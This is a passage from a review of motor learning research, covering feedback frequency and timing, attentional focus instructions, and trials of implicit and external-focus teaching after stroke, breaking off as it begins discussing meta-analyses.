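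Instructions about the arms could also do harm. In *Learning a coordination skill*, Hodges and Franks (2001) told some learners how to move their limbs and varied what the screen showed. The instructions hindered practice when the screen showed the circle. They made little difference when it showed the displacement of each limb, although Hodges and Franks had expected them to help there because the feedback matched the instructions. In an earlier experiment by Hodges and Lee, people given specific instructions were as accurate as people given none until they had to do a second task as well. Only the instructed group then got worse, slipping back into the anti-phase pattern.

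These findings conflict with the theory tested by Ashford and colleagues that demonstrations help most when people need a new pattern of coordination. The circle may explain the conflict. Learners could see on it immediately whether they had found the pattern, whereas a beginner on a tennis court has no such display and may need a demonstration to know what to look for. Hodges similarly concludes that demonstrations and instructions add little early on if learners can already see whether they have reached the goal. They might be more useful later, for refining the movement.

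The circle also had a drawback, because every group got worse when Hodges and Franks removed it in the 2000 experiment. The groups that had received attention-directing instructions declined somewhat less.

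## Experiments on feedback frequency and dependence on guidance

When Hodges and Franks removed the circle, every group's coordination got worse. The learners may have come to rely on the circle, or they may not have learned the movement very well. Most experiments on feedback leave the same doubt, because their final test is done without feedback and there is nothing to compare it with.

For a long time, few researchers tested people without feedback a day or more after practice. McKay (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory*, cites Bilodeau and Bilodeau, who in 1961 considered it established that people do not improve without knowledge of results, improve steadily with it and get worse when it stops. Once researchers began to run these delayed tests, many came to believe that frequent feedback improves performance during practice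 but harms learning.

### What the learner misses under each schedule

Suppose someone practises moving a slide along a track in exactly 1,000 milliseconds, and can find out the actual time only from an experimenter. Over 15 attempts, the experimenter could follow any of these schedules:

| Schedule | What the learner hears | What the learner misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The time after every attempt | Nothing |
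| Constant reduced | The time after every third attempt | Two times out of three |
| Faded | Most of the early times and few of the late ones | Mainly the late times |
| Summary | All 15 times together, after the last attempt | The chance to correct one attempt on the next |
| Bandwidth | Only times that are off by more than, say, 50 milliseconds | The exact size and direction of small errors |
| Learner-chosen | The times the learner asks for | The times the learner doesn't ask for |

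Summary feedback is useful to experimenters because the learner eventually sees every result. If people who get summaries learn more than people who get each result immediately, the amount of information can't explain the difference.

Bandwidth feedback is harder to compare with the others. A learner who knows the rule can infer from silence that the attempt was within 50 milliseconds, so even an attempt without a report provides some feedback. Reports also become rarer as the learner improves, so the schedule fades without any planning.

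The effect of reducing the relative frequency of feedback is hard to isolate, because the reduction also changes either the number of reports or the number of attempts. In 1978 Ho and Shea gave everyone ten reports, so people who received feedback on every attempt made ten attempts, while those who received it on 10 per cent made 100. The 10 per cent group did better on a later test without feedback, but it had also practised ten times as much.

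Schmidt and Shapiro dealt with this by using three groups of 16 students. One group made 102 attempts with 102 reports, another made 102 attempts with 34 reports, and the third made 34 attempts with 34 reports. This is the experiment in which feedback on every third attempt made no significant difference later. The amount of practice mattered a little, since the students who made only 34 attempts were less consistent than the others ten minutes afterwards.

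### Feedback in batches

The clearest evidence against immediate, frequent feedback comes from experiments on summary feedback, which learners see only after a batch of attempts. Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) compared summaries of 1, 5, 10 and 15 attempts, where a summary of one attempt is ordinary feedback. Schmidt and Shapiro give the scores for an experiment with the same design. In it, 72 students tried to move a slide 84 cm along a track in exactly 1,000 milliseconds, reversing direction twice. An experimenter marked the time on a graph after each attempt, but the student saw the graph only when the batch was complete. Each student made about 90 practice attempts (the text gives 140, but the analysis covers 18 blocks of five), then 30 without feedback after ten minutes and another 30 without feedback after two days.

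The main score was bias, the distance between a learner's average time and the target. If the target is 1,000 milliseconds, someone who takes 1,040, 1,050 and 1,060 milliseconds has a bias of 50 milliseconds but very little scatter.

During practice, bias averaged 22.3 milliseconds for students who saw every result at once, and rose with the length of the summary to 52.1 for those who waited for 15. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the groups did about equally well. After two days the order had reversed, and bias was 50.6 milliseconds for the students who had seen every result at once and 25.6 for those who had waited for 15. (Schmidt and Shapiro's text attaches these last two figures to the wrong groups, but their discussion and the published abstract of Schmidt and colleagues agree on the direction.)

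The longest summary produced the smallest bias. Schmidt and colleagues had expected a medium length to work best because they thought a very long summary would give learners too little guidance. If this task has a best length, it may be longer than 15 attempts.

The harm was narrower than the reversal suggests. After two days, the students who had seen every result were aiming for the wrong time, but they moved about as consistently as the others, with scatter between 21 and 24 milliseconds in every group. Schmidt and Shapiro regard such bias as easy to correct, since one or two attempts with feedback may be enough. That wouldn't help a soldier whose first shot has to hit, but a tennis player who can hit a few practice serves before a match might lose very little.

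### Faded schedules and physical guidance

Winstein and Schmidt's 1990 experiments are among those researchers cite most often in favour of reducing feedback. They followed Winstein's doctoral work, which, according to Schmidt and Shapiro, used a harder task than the slide. People moved a lever, reversing direction three times at set moments, and a computer then drew their movement over the pattern they had tried to match. The drawing showed them where the movement went wrong and by how much.

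The results were less uniform than the citations suggest. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list the first of the 1990 experiments among studies in which full feedback did no harm. The advantage of reduced feedback appeared with a faded schedule, in which feedback was frequent at the start and rare by the end. The timing of the missing feedback may therefore matter more than the amount. Beginners need feedback to find out roughly what to do, but once they know, they can judge for themselves.

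Winstein and colleagues later tested whether help does more harm when it controls the movement more strongly. People practised moving to a target with either physical guidance or knowledge of results, which they received either frequently throughout or less and less often as practice went on. Those who had frequent physical guidance did worst on the retention test. On the transfer test, the two groups that had received frequent help were the least accurate.

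The guidance hypothesis predicts this, but there is a simpler explanation for the effect of physical guidance. A person who is guided on nearly every attempt rarely makes the movement unaided, so fading the guidance also gives them more practice at the task that the test measures. This problem doesn't arise with knowledge of results, because the learner makes every movement alone and is told the result afterwards.

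### Feedback that comes too soon

If frequent feedback does harm because learners no longer have to judge their own movements, instant feedback should be harmful too, even when everyone gets the same number of reports. Schmidt and Shapiro tested this with 78 students on the slide. One group saw the result immediately on a timer at the end of the track. For the other two groups, the experimenter covered the timer for eight seconds, and one of these groups had to guess the time before seeing it.

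All three groups received feedback on each of 90 practice attempts and reached about the same level. Two days later, without feedback, the group that had used the instant timer had the largest bias and the most scatter. Its scatter was 167 milliseconds, compared with 142 for the group that had only waited and 103 for the group that had guessed. The groups differed significantly in both bias and scatter, so in this experiment the harm included less consistent timing as well as aiming at the wrong time.

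A repeat with 60 students and 120 practice attempts also found more bias after instant feedback (120 milliseconds) than in the other groups (78 and 60), but individuals varied so much that the difference was not significant. This time the people who had guessed did slightly worse than those who had only waited. Of two further experiments comparing guessing with waiting, one found that guessing improved later scores for men but not for women, and the other found no overall benefit. The evidence against instant feedback is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for making learners guess.

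### Skills that gain from frequent feedback

Learners may need as much information as they can get for a complex movement, unlike for a simple task such as moving a slide for one second. *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* reports a test of this idea. People practised for two days with feedback on all, half or none of their attempts, then performed without feedback on the third day. The group that had received feedback on every attempt started to push later in the movement than the group that had received none, which counts as better technique. The 50 per cent group was in between. The experiment is stronger evidence that some feedback is better than none than that full feedback is better than half, but it does count against the idea that frequent feedback must do harm.

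Shea and Wulf's 1999 balance-board experiment is also hard to reconcile with the guidance hypothesis. As Wulf and colleagues describe it, a screen continuously showed learners the board's position while they balanced, so the feedback was as frequent as possible and came before they had time to guess. The learners with the display nevertheless learned more than those without it.

A feedback schedule may also help with one part of a movement and hinder another. In his 1975 schema theory, Schmidt proposed that people learn the general pattern of a movement separately from its scale, such as its overall speed or force. A throw keeps the same order and rhythm whether the target is near or far, but the thrower has to choose the force. *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing* followed up earlier findings that less frequent feedback can improve learning of the pattern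 but impair learning of the scale. Its participants practised three movements with the same rhythm at different overall speeds, and the researchers gave feedback on rhythm and speed separately. If the distinction holds, reduced feedback should be least useful for a task that mainly requires the right amount of force.

### Putting without seeing the ball stop

Putting over a fixed distance is such a task. McKay asked people with little golf experience to putt to a spot 1.83 m away, with a curtain hiding where the ball stopped. On putts with feedback, the experimenter then told them how far the ball was from the target in each direction, in 5 cm units.

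Everyone made ten blocks of five putts. Half of them heard the result of every putt. The other half heard the results of 25 of the 50 putts on a faded schedule, with four results in the first block, three in each of the next four, two in each of the four after that and one in the last. Within each half, some people chose the colour of the ball for each putt and others used colours that someone else had chosen. The next day, everyone putted without feedback, first to the same spot and then to one further away.

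The scores for the first 56 people, averaged over those who did and did not choose the colour, were:

| Average distance from the target (cm) | Before practice | Last practice block | Next day | Next day, further target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on every putt | 52.2 | 21.9 | 31.0 | 46.5 |
| Faded feedback | 36.0 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 53.8 |

People who had depended on feedback should have got worse when it stopped. Both halves of the group got worse by the same 9 cm, although one half had just been told all five of its results and the other only one of five.

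The people on the faded schedule happened to be much better before practice began. With this adjusted for, full feedback had a small, barely significant advantage across the last practice block and the next day's tests (p = 0.049). McKay then tested 16 more people, assigning them to even out the groups, and the advantage was no longer significant. In the published version, *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning* (2020), the researchers call the effects trivially small.

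Choosing the colour of the ball made hardly any difference (g = 0.1), although OPTIMAL theory predicts a benefit. A moderate benefit is still possible, since the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.33 to 0.53. In McKay's larger experiment, 128 people threw darts, and those who chose the colour of their dart flights did no better on the transfer test than those who didn't.

Fifty putts may also be too few for people to become dependent on guidance. However, Schmidt and Shapiro's students made only about 90 attempts, and each took about a second.

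### Choosing when to hear the result

Learners who choose when to receive feedback could ask for it when they are unsure and skip it when they can already feel what went wrong. Experimenters usually test this by yoking each learner to a partner, who receives feedback on their own performance after the same-numbered attempts without having asked for it, so that the two differ only in whether they had a choice.

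St. Germain, McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous*, tested the effect of choosing when to receive feedback in two experiments with 228 people in total. Participants swung a hidden lever out to 40° and back with the left arm, aiming to reach the turning point in 225 milliseconds. Half chose 24 of 72 practice attempts on which to receive feedback. Each of the others was yoked to one of these participants and received feedback on the same attempts. In the first experiment, some participants were told the exact size and direction of their errors, and others only the direction, as in "too far". In the second, participants were told only whether they had hit or missed.

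About a day later, without feedback, the choosers were ahead by g = 0.05, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.23. Choosing did not make people feel more autonomous or competent, and it did not help them estimate their own errors. The content of the feedback mattered more. People who learned the direction of their errors improved, whether or not they also learned the exact size, while those who heard only "hit" or "miss" did not. A hit required exactly 40° or 225 milliseconds, so this second group heard "miss" almost every time.

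This is strong evidence against a large benefit from choice, because the groups were much bigger than usual. But everyone had to take exactly 24 reports, so the choosers could decide when to hear a result but not how often. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about learners who are free to ask for help every time or never. It also can't show whether either group became dependent on feedback, since both received it on a third of their attempts.

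### Less feedback or less of a bad focus

Wulf and colleagues' experiment on children's throw-ins bears on why less feedback might help. They based it on a 1998 experiment in which Weeks and Kordus gave children one of eight remarks about technique after either every throw or every third throw. Children who heard fewer remarks learned better form. Most of the remarks mentioned the body. Wulf and colleagues used the same remarks for two groups of 12 children and reworded them for two other groups, changing "Feet should remain on the ground", for example, to "The sneakers should remain on the ground".

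The children made 30 practice throws. They then threw without feedback immediately afterwards and again the next day. Their average form scores on the transfer tests, out of 8, were:

| | Remark after every throw | Remark after every third throw |
|---|---|---|
| External wording | 5.95 | 5.25 |
| Internal wording | 5.05 | 5.30 |

Only the children who heard an external remark after every throw did significantly better than the rest. This contradicts the view that frequent feedback always harms learning, but it supports only half of Wulf and colleagues' explanation. If frequent feedback had hurt learning in earlier studies by reminding people of their bodies, the children who heard internal remarks should have learned more when they heard fewer. The difference between hearing more and fewer internal remarks was small and not significant, even though Weeks and Kordus had used the same remarks.

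An earlier experiment by Wulf and others on lofted soccer kicks found the other half of the predicted pattern, so each half has now appeared in one experiment. Internal feedback worked significantly better when it was less frequent, but external feedback did not work significantly better when it was more frequent.

The judges in the throw-in experiment gave one point for each of the eight aspects of technique that the remarks covered, so the technique scores partly reflect how well the children followed the remarks. The groups did not differ in accuracy. Every child also saw where the ball landed and heard a score after each throw, so knowledge of results stayed at 100 per cent and only the remarks became less frequent.

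### Dependence or less learning

A poor score on a test without feedback can come from dependence on the feedback or from having learned less. The following invented scores show why the test can't tell these apart by itself:

| Average error (cm), lower is better | Later test with feedback | Later test without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Faded practice | 12 | 15 |
| Full practice, if learners depend on feedback | 12 | 20 |
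| Full practice, if learners have learned less | 17 | 20 |

Learners who had full feedback in practice may depend on it, or they may have learned less than those whose feedback was faded. Under either explanation, they score 20 cm on a test without feedback, 5 cm worse than the faded group, so a test with feedback is needed to tell the explanations apart. If they depend on feedback, removing it worsens their score by 8 cm, compared with 3 cm for the faded group. If they have learned less, removing it worsens both groups' scores by 3 cm, and the full-feedback group does worse on both tests.

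Testing each practice group under each test condition in this way also shows whether a group did well only because the test resembled its practice. A faded schedule ends with long stretches without feedback, so a later test without feedback is less of a change for learners who practised on that schedule.

Without a crossed design, an effect of test conditions can look like an effect of practice. In 1978 Hogan and Yanowitz found that people who guessed their errors during practice did better on a later test, but those people also guessed during the test. Schmidt and Shapiro had half of each practice group guess during the test and half not. In one of their experiments, ten minutes after practice, bias was 26.6 milliseconds for people who guessed during the test and 35.4 milliseconds for those who did not. Hogan and Yanowitz's result could therefore have come from guessing during the test,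 without any difference in learning.

Feedback that comes after an attempt complicates the design, because it can't improve the first attempt of a test and teaches the learner during later ones. It is better to give the two tests to different people and measure how quickly their errors shrink. If learners who practiced with full feedback catch up after one or two reports, they had probably kept the movement and lost only their sense of the target.

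Experiments on physical guidance need a different comparison, because a harness that prevents errors makes everyone perform equally well while it is on, however much they have learned. The experimenter could add a group that practices without guidance and makes only as many attempts as the faded group makes unaided, much as Schmidt and Shapiro included students with 34 attempts and 34 reports. If this group did as well as the faded group, the guided attempts had taught people little. If it also did better than people who had made the same number of unaided attempts among many more guided ones, the guidance had impaired learning.

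Changes in accuracy during a test without feedback can also help distinguish poor learning from dependence on feedback. Someone who never learned the movement well should be inaccurate from the first attempt, while someone who can do it but can't detect errors should start well and drift. In the summary experiment's test ten minutes after practice, errors tended to grow among students who had received results after every attempt or every five attempts, and to shrink among those who had received them after every 10 or 15. This pattern was significant and is probably the best sign in these experiments of dependence in the strict sense, although the groups' average scores on the same test did not differ.

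### From scores to coaching speech

Apart from the soccer experiments, nearly all of this work gave learners times, distances, displays or physical guidance. Coaches mostly talk, and their remarks differ from scores in ways that affect what a learner lacks when the remarks stop.

A score, such as a time of 1,060 milliseconds, is new information that a learner can't work out for certain without hearing it. A coach's remark about keeping the sneakers on the ground is the same each time, so a child who has heard it twice can remember it when the coach says nothing. Cutting such remarks to every third throw therefore takes away much less information than cutting scores to every third attempt. Reduced coaching might then do less harm during practice than reduced scores, but also do less to make learners judge for themselves.

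Other remarks tell learners something they may be unable to notice alone. Schmidt and Shapiro give the example of an instructor who says "You jerked the trigger that time" to someone who has missed. A shooter who can't feel the jerk may well need the instructor for longer than one who only needs to know where the shot went. Schmidt and Shapiro point out that patterns of movement are hard to measure quickly enough to report after each attempt, which is one reason experimenters mostly give scores instead.

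Learners in sport can also usually see the result when the coach is silent, whereas people in the slide experiments could not.

All these experiments changed what learners received during or after a movement. None withdrew a spoken prompt given before the movement, such as telling a golfer to "turn your shoulders" before every swing, so they can't show whether the golfer would remember to turn without the prompt.

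## Trials with patients and observations of therapists and coaches

Unlike experimenters, who script their instructions, therapists and coaches improvise them for someone struggling with a particular movement. Some researchers have filmed treatment sessions to find out what therapists say, and others have tested whether different words would help patients. Most of this work concerns stroke, which often weakens one side of the body and may also damage parts of the brain involved in learning movements.

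### What therapists say

In *Principles of Motor Learning to Support Neuroplasticity After ACL Injury*, an article about recovery from knee ligament surgery, Gokeler, Neuhaus and colleagues (2019) repeat the often-quoted figure that "95% of physical therapists provide instructions with such an internal focus". They cite *Use of information feedback and attentional focus of feedback*, in which Durham, Van Vliet and colleagues (2008) filmed eight physiotherapists treating eight patients with an arm weakened by stroke.

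Durham and colleagues identified 1,914 statements by eight therapists. About 13 per cent (247) were feedback, and the rest were instructions or encouragement. Of the feedback statements, 236 (95.5 per cent) had an internal focus. That percentage is a share of feedback statements, not of therapists or instructions.

The study does support the broader point that these therapists talked more about the body than about the effects of moving it. In interviews and questionnaires, they also reported using an external focus more than they did on film, which is a reason to distrust surveys of practitioners' own habits. In *Internal and External Focus of Attention During Gait Re-Education*, Johnson, Burridge and Demain observed therapists retraining patients to walk after stroke and found that these therapists also favoured an internal focus.

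Such counts depend on how researchers classify the remarks. *Direction of attentional focus in prosthetic training* reports 904 statements from 20 sessions in which prosthetists taught people to use an artificial leg. The prosthetists gave an instruction or feedback about every 22 seconds, and the researchers classed 64 per cent of the statements as internal and 9 per cent as external. But three quarters of the "internal" statements were about the prosthesis. If an artificial leg counts as an implement, like a putter or the wheels of a ski simulator, only 15 per cent of the statements were internal and 57 per cent were external. Experienced users may feel the leg as part of the body while new users don't. If so, the same remark would be internal for an experienced user and external for a new one.

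Experts disagree about simpler cases too. Johnson, Burridge and Demain (2021), in *Development of lower limb training interventions that promote an external focus*, showed a panel of clinicians and researchers videos of exercises and asked where the patient's attention would go. Most thought that "touch your shoulder against the marker" would direct attention outwards, but one objected that naming the shoulder might direct it to the body. Only 42 per cent agreed that an analogy, such as standing up as if to greet the Queen, promotes an external focus. The whole panel agreed that a therapist can add a demonstration to an external instruction and keep the focus external.

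None of these counts covers sports coaches, so they can't show whether coaches talk about the body as much as therapists do. Even a good count of what coaches say would not show how athletes use the instructions. Gottwald and colleagues, for example, describe elite golfers who did not consistently adopt the focus their coaches advocated.

### A hint about a repeating pattern

In *Providing Explicit Information Disrupts Implicit Motor Learning After Basal Ganglia Stroke*, Boyd and Winstein (2004) tested whether patients learn better when they know what they are practising. They recruited ten people who had had a stroke in the basal ganglia at least six months earlier, and ten healthy people of similar age. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help people select and prepare movements. Everyone used a lever to follow a cross that moved up and down as it travelled across a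 screen for 30 seconds. The middle third of its path was the same every time, and the rest changed. The patients used their less affected arm so that weakness would not hide what they had learned.

Everyone made 50 attempts a day for three days. Five of the patients and five of the healthy people were told about the pattern in stages. They heard nothing about it on the first day. On the second day they learned that part of the path repeated, and on the third they studied a picture of that part for 5 to 10 minutes. The other ten were told only to track as accurately as possible. On the fourth day everyone made ten more attempts, with no information or reminders.

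By the end of the third day, the patients who knew about the pattern were following it worse than those who didn't (P = 0.01). The two groups had been similar at the end of the first day (P = 0.41), before anyone received information, which makes it more likely that the information caused the difference. The information made no significant difference to healthy people's errors during practice, but on the fourth day those who had received it did better than those who hadn't (P = 0.02). The informed patients still did worse than the uninformed patients that day, but the difference was no longer significant (P = 0.08). However, the effect of the information on the fourth day differed significantly between patients and healthy people (P = 0.03), and this is the best evidence in the study.

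The time by which people lagged behind the cross on the fourth day suggests how the information helped:

| Average lag (milliseconds) | Told about the pattern | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 109 | 172 |
| People with basal ganglia stroke | 160 | 144 |

The healthy people who knew about the pattern were probably anticipating it. The patients' lags did not differ significantly (P = 0.40).

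Boyd and Winstein suggest that the information overloaded the patients' working memory, but the patients may never have absorbed it. When asked at the end of the third day whether they recognised the pattern, they were right only 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 73 per cent for the healthy people. If the patients were searching for a pattern they couldn't recognise, a clearer hint might have done less harm.

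### What groups of five can show

A little arithmetic shows how weak such small samples are. The figures below assume an ordinary comparison of two groups of five.

- The difference is significant only if it exceeds 2.306 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 1.46 standard deviations, where 2.306 is the critical value for ten people.
- If the true difference is half a standard deviation, the study has about an 11 per cent chance of detecting it.
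- P = 0.08 corresponds to g = 1.15, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 2.4.

The patients' result on the fourth day is therefore compatible with both no lasting harm and enormous harm. A statistically significant result from groups this small probably also exaggerates the effect, because only a very large difference can reach significance.

The groups also differed from the start. The patients who received information had had their strokes an average of 28 months earlier, compared with 10 months for the other patients. Chance could easily produce this difference with five people in a group, but the difference could still have affected the results. The study is a good reason to test explicit information in more patients, but not to withhold it from everyone who has had a stroke.

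### Reaching and stepping after stroke

The first experiments on the focus of attention after stroke had encouraging results. *Effect of Attentional Focus Instructions on Motor Learning and Performance* (Piccoli, Rossettini and colleagues, 2018) describes one by Fasoli and colleagues in which patients took a can off a shelf, put an apple into a basket and moved a coffee mug onto a saucer. With an external focus, patients' hands reached a higher peak speed in all three tasks. Patients also finished the can and mug tasks significantly sooner, while the difference in the apple task narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). On a measure of how often the hand sped up and slowed down, the external focus had a clear advantage in only one task.

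In *Attentional focus of feedback for improving performance of reach-to-grasp after stroke*, Durham, Sackley and colleagues (2014) gave the same patients both kinds of feedback in turn. According to *The Use of Extrinsic Performance Feedback and Reward*, in one condition patients had to think about lifting the arm higher, and in the other about being higher off the table. Some movements, including placing a jar on a table, were quicker with the external wording. The trial scored 4 out of 10 on a standard quality scale, partly because the assessors knew which feedback each patient had received.

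In a third experiment, by Mückel and Mehrholz, seated patients shifted their weight 8.7 cm to the side with an external focus and 4.5 cm with an internal one.

Kal, van der Kamp and colleagues (2015), in *Stay Focused! The Effects of Internal and External Focus of Attention*, found no such advantage for leg movements. They asked 39 people, on average more than nine years after a stroke, to sit and swing one leg back and forth for a minute at a comfortable pace. Patients were told to focus either on bending and straightening the leg (internal focus) or on placing the foot in front of and behind a line on the floor (external focus). They did this with each leg, sometimes while naming words that began with a given letter or responding to the sound of a car horn.

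In an earlier experiment with the same task, healthy adults moved faster and more smoothly with the external instruction, and coped better with a second task. The patients' speed did not differ significantly between the two instructions (p = 0.34). They tended to cope slightly better with a second task with the internal instruction, but not significantly so (p = 0.065).

Kal and colleagues suspect that habit explains the result. After years of hearing therapists talk about their bodies, many patients are used to controlling their movements consciously, so attending to a line on the floor may have been unfamiliar and more demanding. Consistent with this, patients who reported more conscious control in daily life did relatively worse with the external instruction (p = 0.01). This result comes from a series of exploratory analyses, so it needs to be replicated. The external instruction also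 mentioned the foot, which some experts on the panel would have tried to avoid.

After injuries that spare the brain, the results look more like those from healthy learners. Gokeler and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had had knee ligament surgery hopped as far as they could on one leg. Those who thought about pushing off hard from the floor landed with their knees more bent than those who thought about straightening their knees quickly. A more bent landing may put less strain on the ligament. However, the internal cue was to straighten the knees at take-off, so some people may have kept them straighter on landing too. In another experiment, people with a sprained ankle balanced better with an external focus, and the advantage remained in a retention test.

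Piccoli and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, which also covered Parkinson's disease and had between 16 and 42 participants each. Eight had no follow-up test. Most of this evidence therefore concerns what patients do straight after hearing an instruction, with very little on what they learn.

### Deliberate and automatic learning on a treadmill

The argument for teaching stroke patients implicitly is that many have poor working memory and should do better with methods that need less of it. This assumes that their implicit learning still works after the stroke.

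Wood, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit and implicit locomotor learning in individuals with chronic hemiparetic stroke*, measured both kinds of learning in one task. Participants walked on a treadmill with a separate belt for each leg, one running twice as fast as the other. This makes people's steps uneven at first, but they gradually correct them without trying. For the first 40 strides, a screen also showed the length of each step and a target, so people could correct their steps deliberately. The screen then went blank and the researchers told everyone to walk comfortably.

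If people can drop a deliberate correction at once, the amount by which their steps become uneven again when the screen goes blank measures explicit learning. To use invented numbers, if someone has corrected 80 per cent of the unevenness with the screen on and 50 per cent just after it goes blank, the deliberate part is 30 per cent. After eight minutes the belts returned to the same speed, which made steps uneven in the opposite direction, and the size of this unevenness measured implicit learning.

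The 17 people with stroke did worse than 18 healthy people on both explicit and implicit learning, though neither difference was certain. On a scale where 1 is a complete correction, explicit learning was lower by 0.09 (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.25) and implicit learning by 0.10 (−0.02 to 0.21). Wood and colleagues found stronger evidence of an explicit deficit when they fitted a model to every stride. In the model, deliberate control removes a fixed share of the error that implicit learning leaves, and that share was 0.23 lower in the people with stroke (0.06 to 0.40).

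Earlier treadmill studies tested the two kinds of learning separately and found both largely intact after stroke, although implicit learning was slower. They usually gave people 10 to 15 minutes to adapt, so the patients in the newer study may have had too little time. None of these studies compared ways of teaching, but if stroke also slows implicit learning, poor working memory alone is not enough reason to prefer implicit methods.

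### Trials of whole treatments

Trials that last for weeks have so far found little difference between instructions. Piccoli and colleagues describe one by Kim and colleagues in which patients trained a weak arm for four weeks with a robotic device, moving a virtual ball towards targets. Both the internal-focus and the external-focus groups improved and had kept their gains four weeks later. Johnson and colleagues list this trial, and one of balance training after stroke, among those that found no benefit from an external focus. In the arm trial, the groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire meant to check the patients' focus, so they may have attended to much the same things.

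*Implicit and explicit motor learning interventions have similar effects on walking speed* (Jie, Kleynen and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest trial of analogies after stroke. Physiotherapists visited 79 people at home, on average about six years after their stroke, for nine half-hour sessions over three weeks. They first worked out what was slowing each person down. One group then practised with analogies chosen to suit each patient, such as walking as if following footprints in the sand, and the other received detailed instructions about the movement. The assessors did not know which group each patient was in.

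| Average walking speed (metres per second) | Before | After training | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Detailed instructions | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The estimated difference between the groups was 0.02 metres per second both after training and a month later, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals extended no further than 0.09 in either direction. Jie and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of 0.16 would matter to patients, and the trial makes one that large very unlikely. They also cite a lower threshold of 0.06 for a worthwhile change within a group, and the trial can't exclude a difference of that size.

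There was no untreated group, so the improvement in both groups might have come from the extra practice, the therapists' visits or familiarity with the test. Still, the result suggests that patients lose little if the therapist uses whichever method comes more naturally.

A newer project has tried to change how therapists across whole hospital units talk to patients. In *A pilot cluster randomised controlled trial, of an IMPlicit learning approach*, known as IMPS, Johnson, Burridge and colleagues randomly assigned four British stroke units to an implicit approach and four to their usual care. The 51 patients were on average six days past their stroke. Therapists in the implicit group gave fewer instructions and less feedback, and tried to direct patients' attention outwards. Videos showed that therapists in the two groups differed clearly in how often they gave instructions and what kind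 they gave.

Assigning whole units means a therapist doesn't have to switch between two ways of talking, but it requires more patients, because patients in the same unit tend to have similar results. The number needed under individual assignment is usually multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ is the share of the variation in results that is between units. With 30 patients per unit and a ρ of 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the trial would need 2.45 times as many patients.

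The pilot tested whether such a trial was feasible, not whether patients recovered better, and Johnson and colleagues call for a larger study to test recovery. In the implicit approach, patients both hear less and attend to something else, so even if they recover better in the larger study, it won't show which change helped them.

### Why a laboratory effect may disappear in a trial

The laboratory studies and the trials often measured different things. Fasoli and colleagues measured how fast a patient's hand moved just after the patient heard a cue, while Jie and colleagues measured walking speed up to a month after the last session. Both results could be correct if a cue helps only while the patient is using it, as the dart experiments in which people switched focus suggested.

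The two kinds of instruction also become more alike in practice. Jie and colleagues mention a basketball experiment that compared eight rules with one analogy. In their own trial, therapists logged an average of 5.2 rules per patient in the detailed group and 0.4 in the analogy group. Patients later reported using an average of 2.4 and 0.4 rules, respectively, when walking. Because this difference is only two rules, the trial is a weak test of a theory about long lists of rules.

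Some patients already had rules from earlier therapists, or from a partner or daughter. One therapist needed four of the nine sessions to find the right approach for a patient in the analogy group. Therapists also gave fewer rules to patients with poorer cognitive scores (4.1 on average, compared with 5.6 for the others). That was sensible treatment, but it reduced the contrast between the groups for the patients whom a long list of rules should have harmed most.

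An average can also hide opposite effects in different people. If analogies made 60 per cent of patients faster by 0.10 metres per second and 40 per cent slower by the same amount, the average benefit would be 0.02 metres per second, the same size as the difference in the walking trial. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the choice of instruction hardly mattered, even though it would have changed every patient's speed by 0.10 metres per second.

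It is less clear that patients differ in this way. In *The Dominance of Attentional Focus in Sitting Postural Control*, Sawai, Murata and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people with stroke to lean forward from a chair and reach as far as they could. Seventeen reached further when they attended to the board they were pushing, and eight when they attended to the hand. Sawai and colleagues conclude that some patients do better with one focus and some with the other. But if the wording made no difference to anyone, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. Some of the differences in reach were also small, and nobody repeated the comparison on another day to see whether each patient did better with the same focus again.

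They also found that patients who reached further with the internal cue were more likely to favour it. This is hard to interpret because they calculated each patient's preference by subtracting that same score, so a patient who happened to do well with the internal cue would have appeared to prefer it.

An experiment by Sakurada and colleagues, described by Piccoli and colleagues, is more convincing because it measured a relevant trait first. Patients who mainly pictured movements traced a path more accurately with an external focus, while those who mainly imagined how movements feel were more accurate with an internal one. If this holds up in larger samples, a therapist could ask a patient a few questions before choosing an instruction.

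Finally, walking speed is a coarse measure of what a patient has learned, because it also depends on strength, stiffness, balance and confidence. An analogy could make someone's steps more even without making that person noticeably faster. Jie and colleagues also tested more directly whether analogies make walking more automatic, by having patients walk while counting tones, but the counting was too easy for some patients and too hard for others, and the results varied too much to interpret. Adjusting the counting to each patient's ability beforehand would have made the test fairer.

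## Meta-analyses, replications and the dispute over publication bias

Most of the experiments and trials described so far were too small to settle much on their own. A meta-analysis pools their effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This works if the published experiments are a fair sample of all those run. If researchers and journals tend to leave out disappointing results, the pooled estimate will be precise but wrong. Two teams have analysed the same experiments on attentional focus and disagree about whether disappointing results are missing.

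### The case for an external focus

*Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues, including Wulf, 2021) pooled peer-reviewed experiments published in English between 1998 and April 2019. For immediate performance, it used only experiments in which the same people tried both kinds of focus. For learning, it used experiments that gave each group one kind of instruction and tested everyone at least a day later without the instruction.

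Chua and colleagues found that an external focus had an advantage of g = 0.26 for performance and 0.58 for both retention and transfer. The advantage did not differ significantly with age, health or skill, so they concluded that it applies very widely. Six other meta-analyses, most of them on a single type of task such as jumping or sprinting, had also found an advantage for an external focus.

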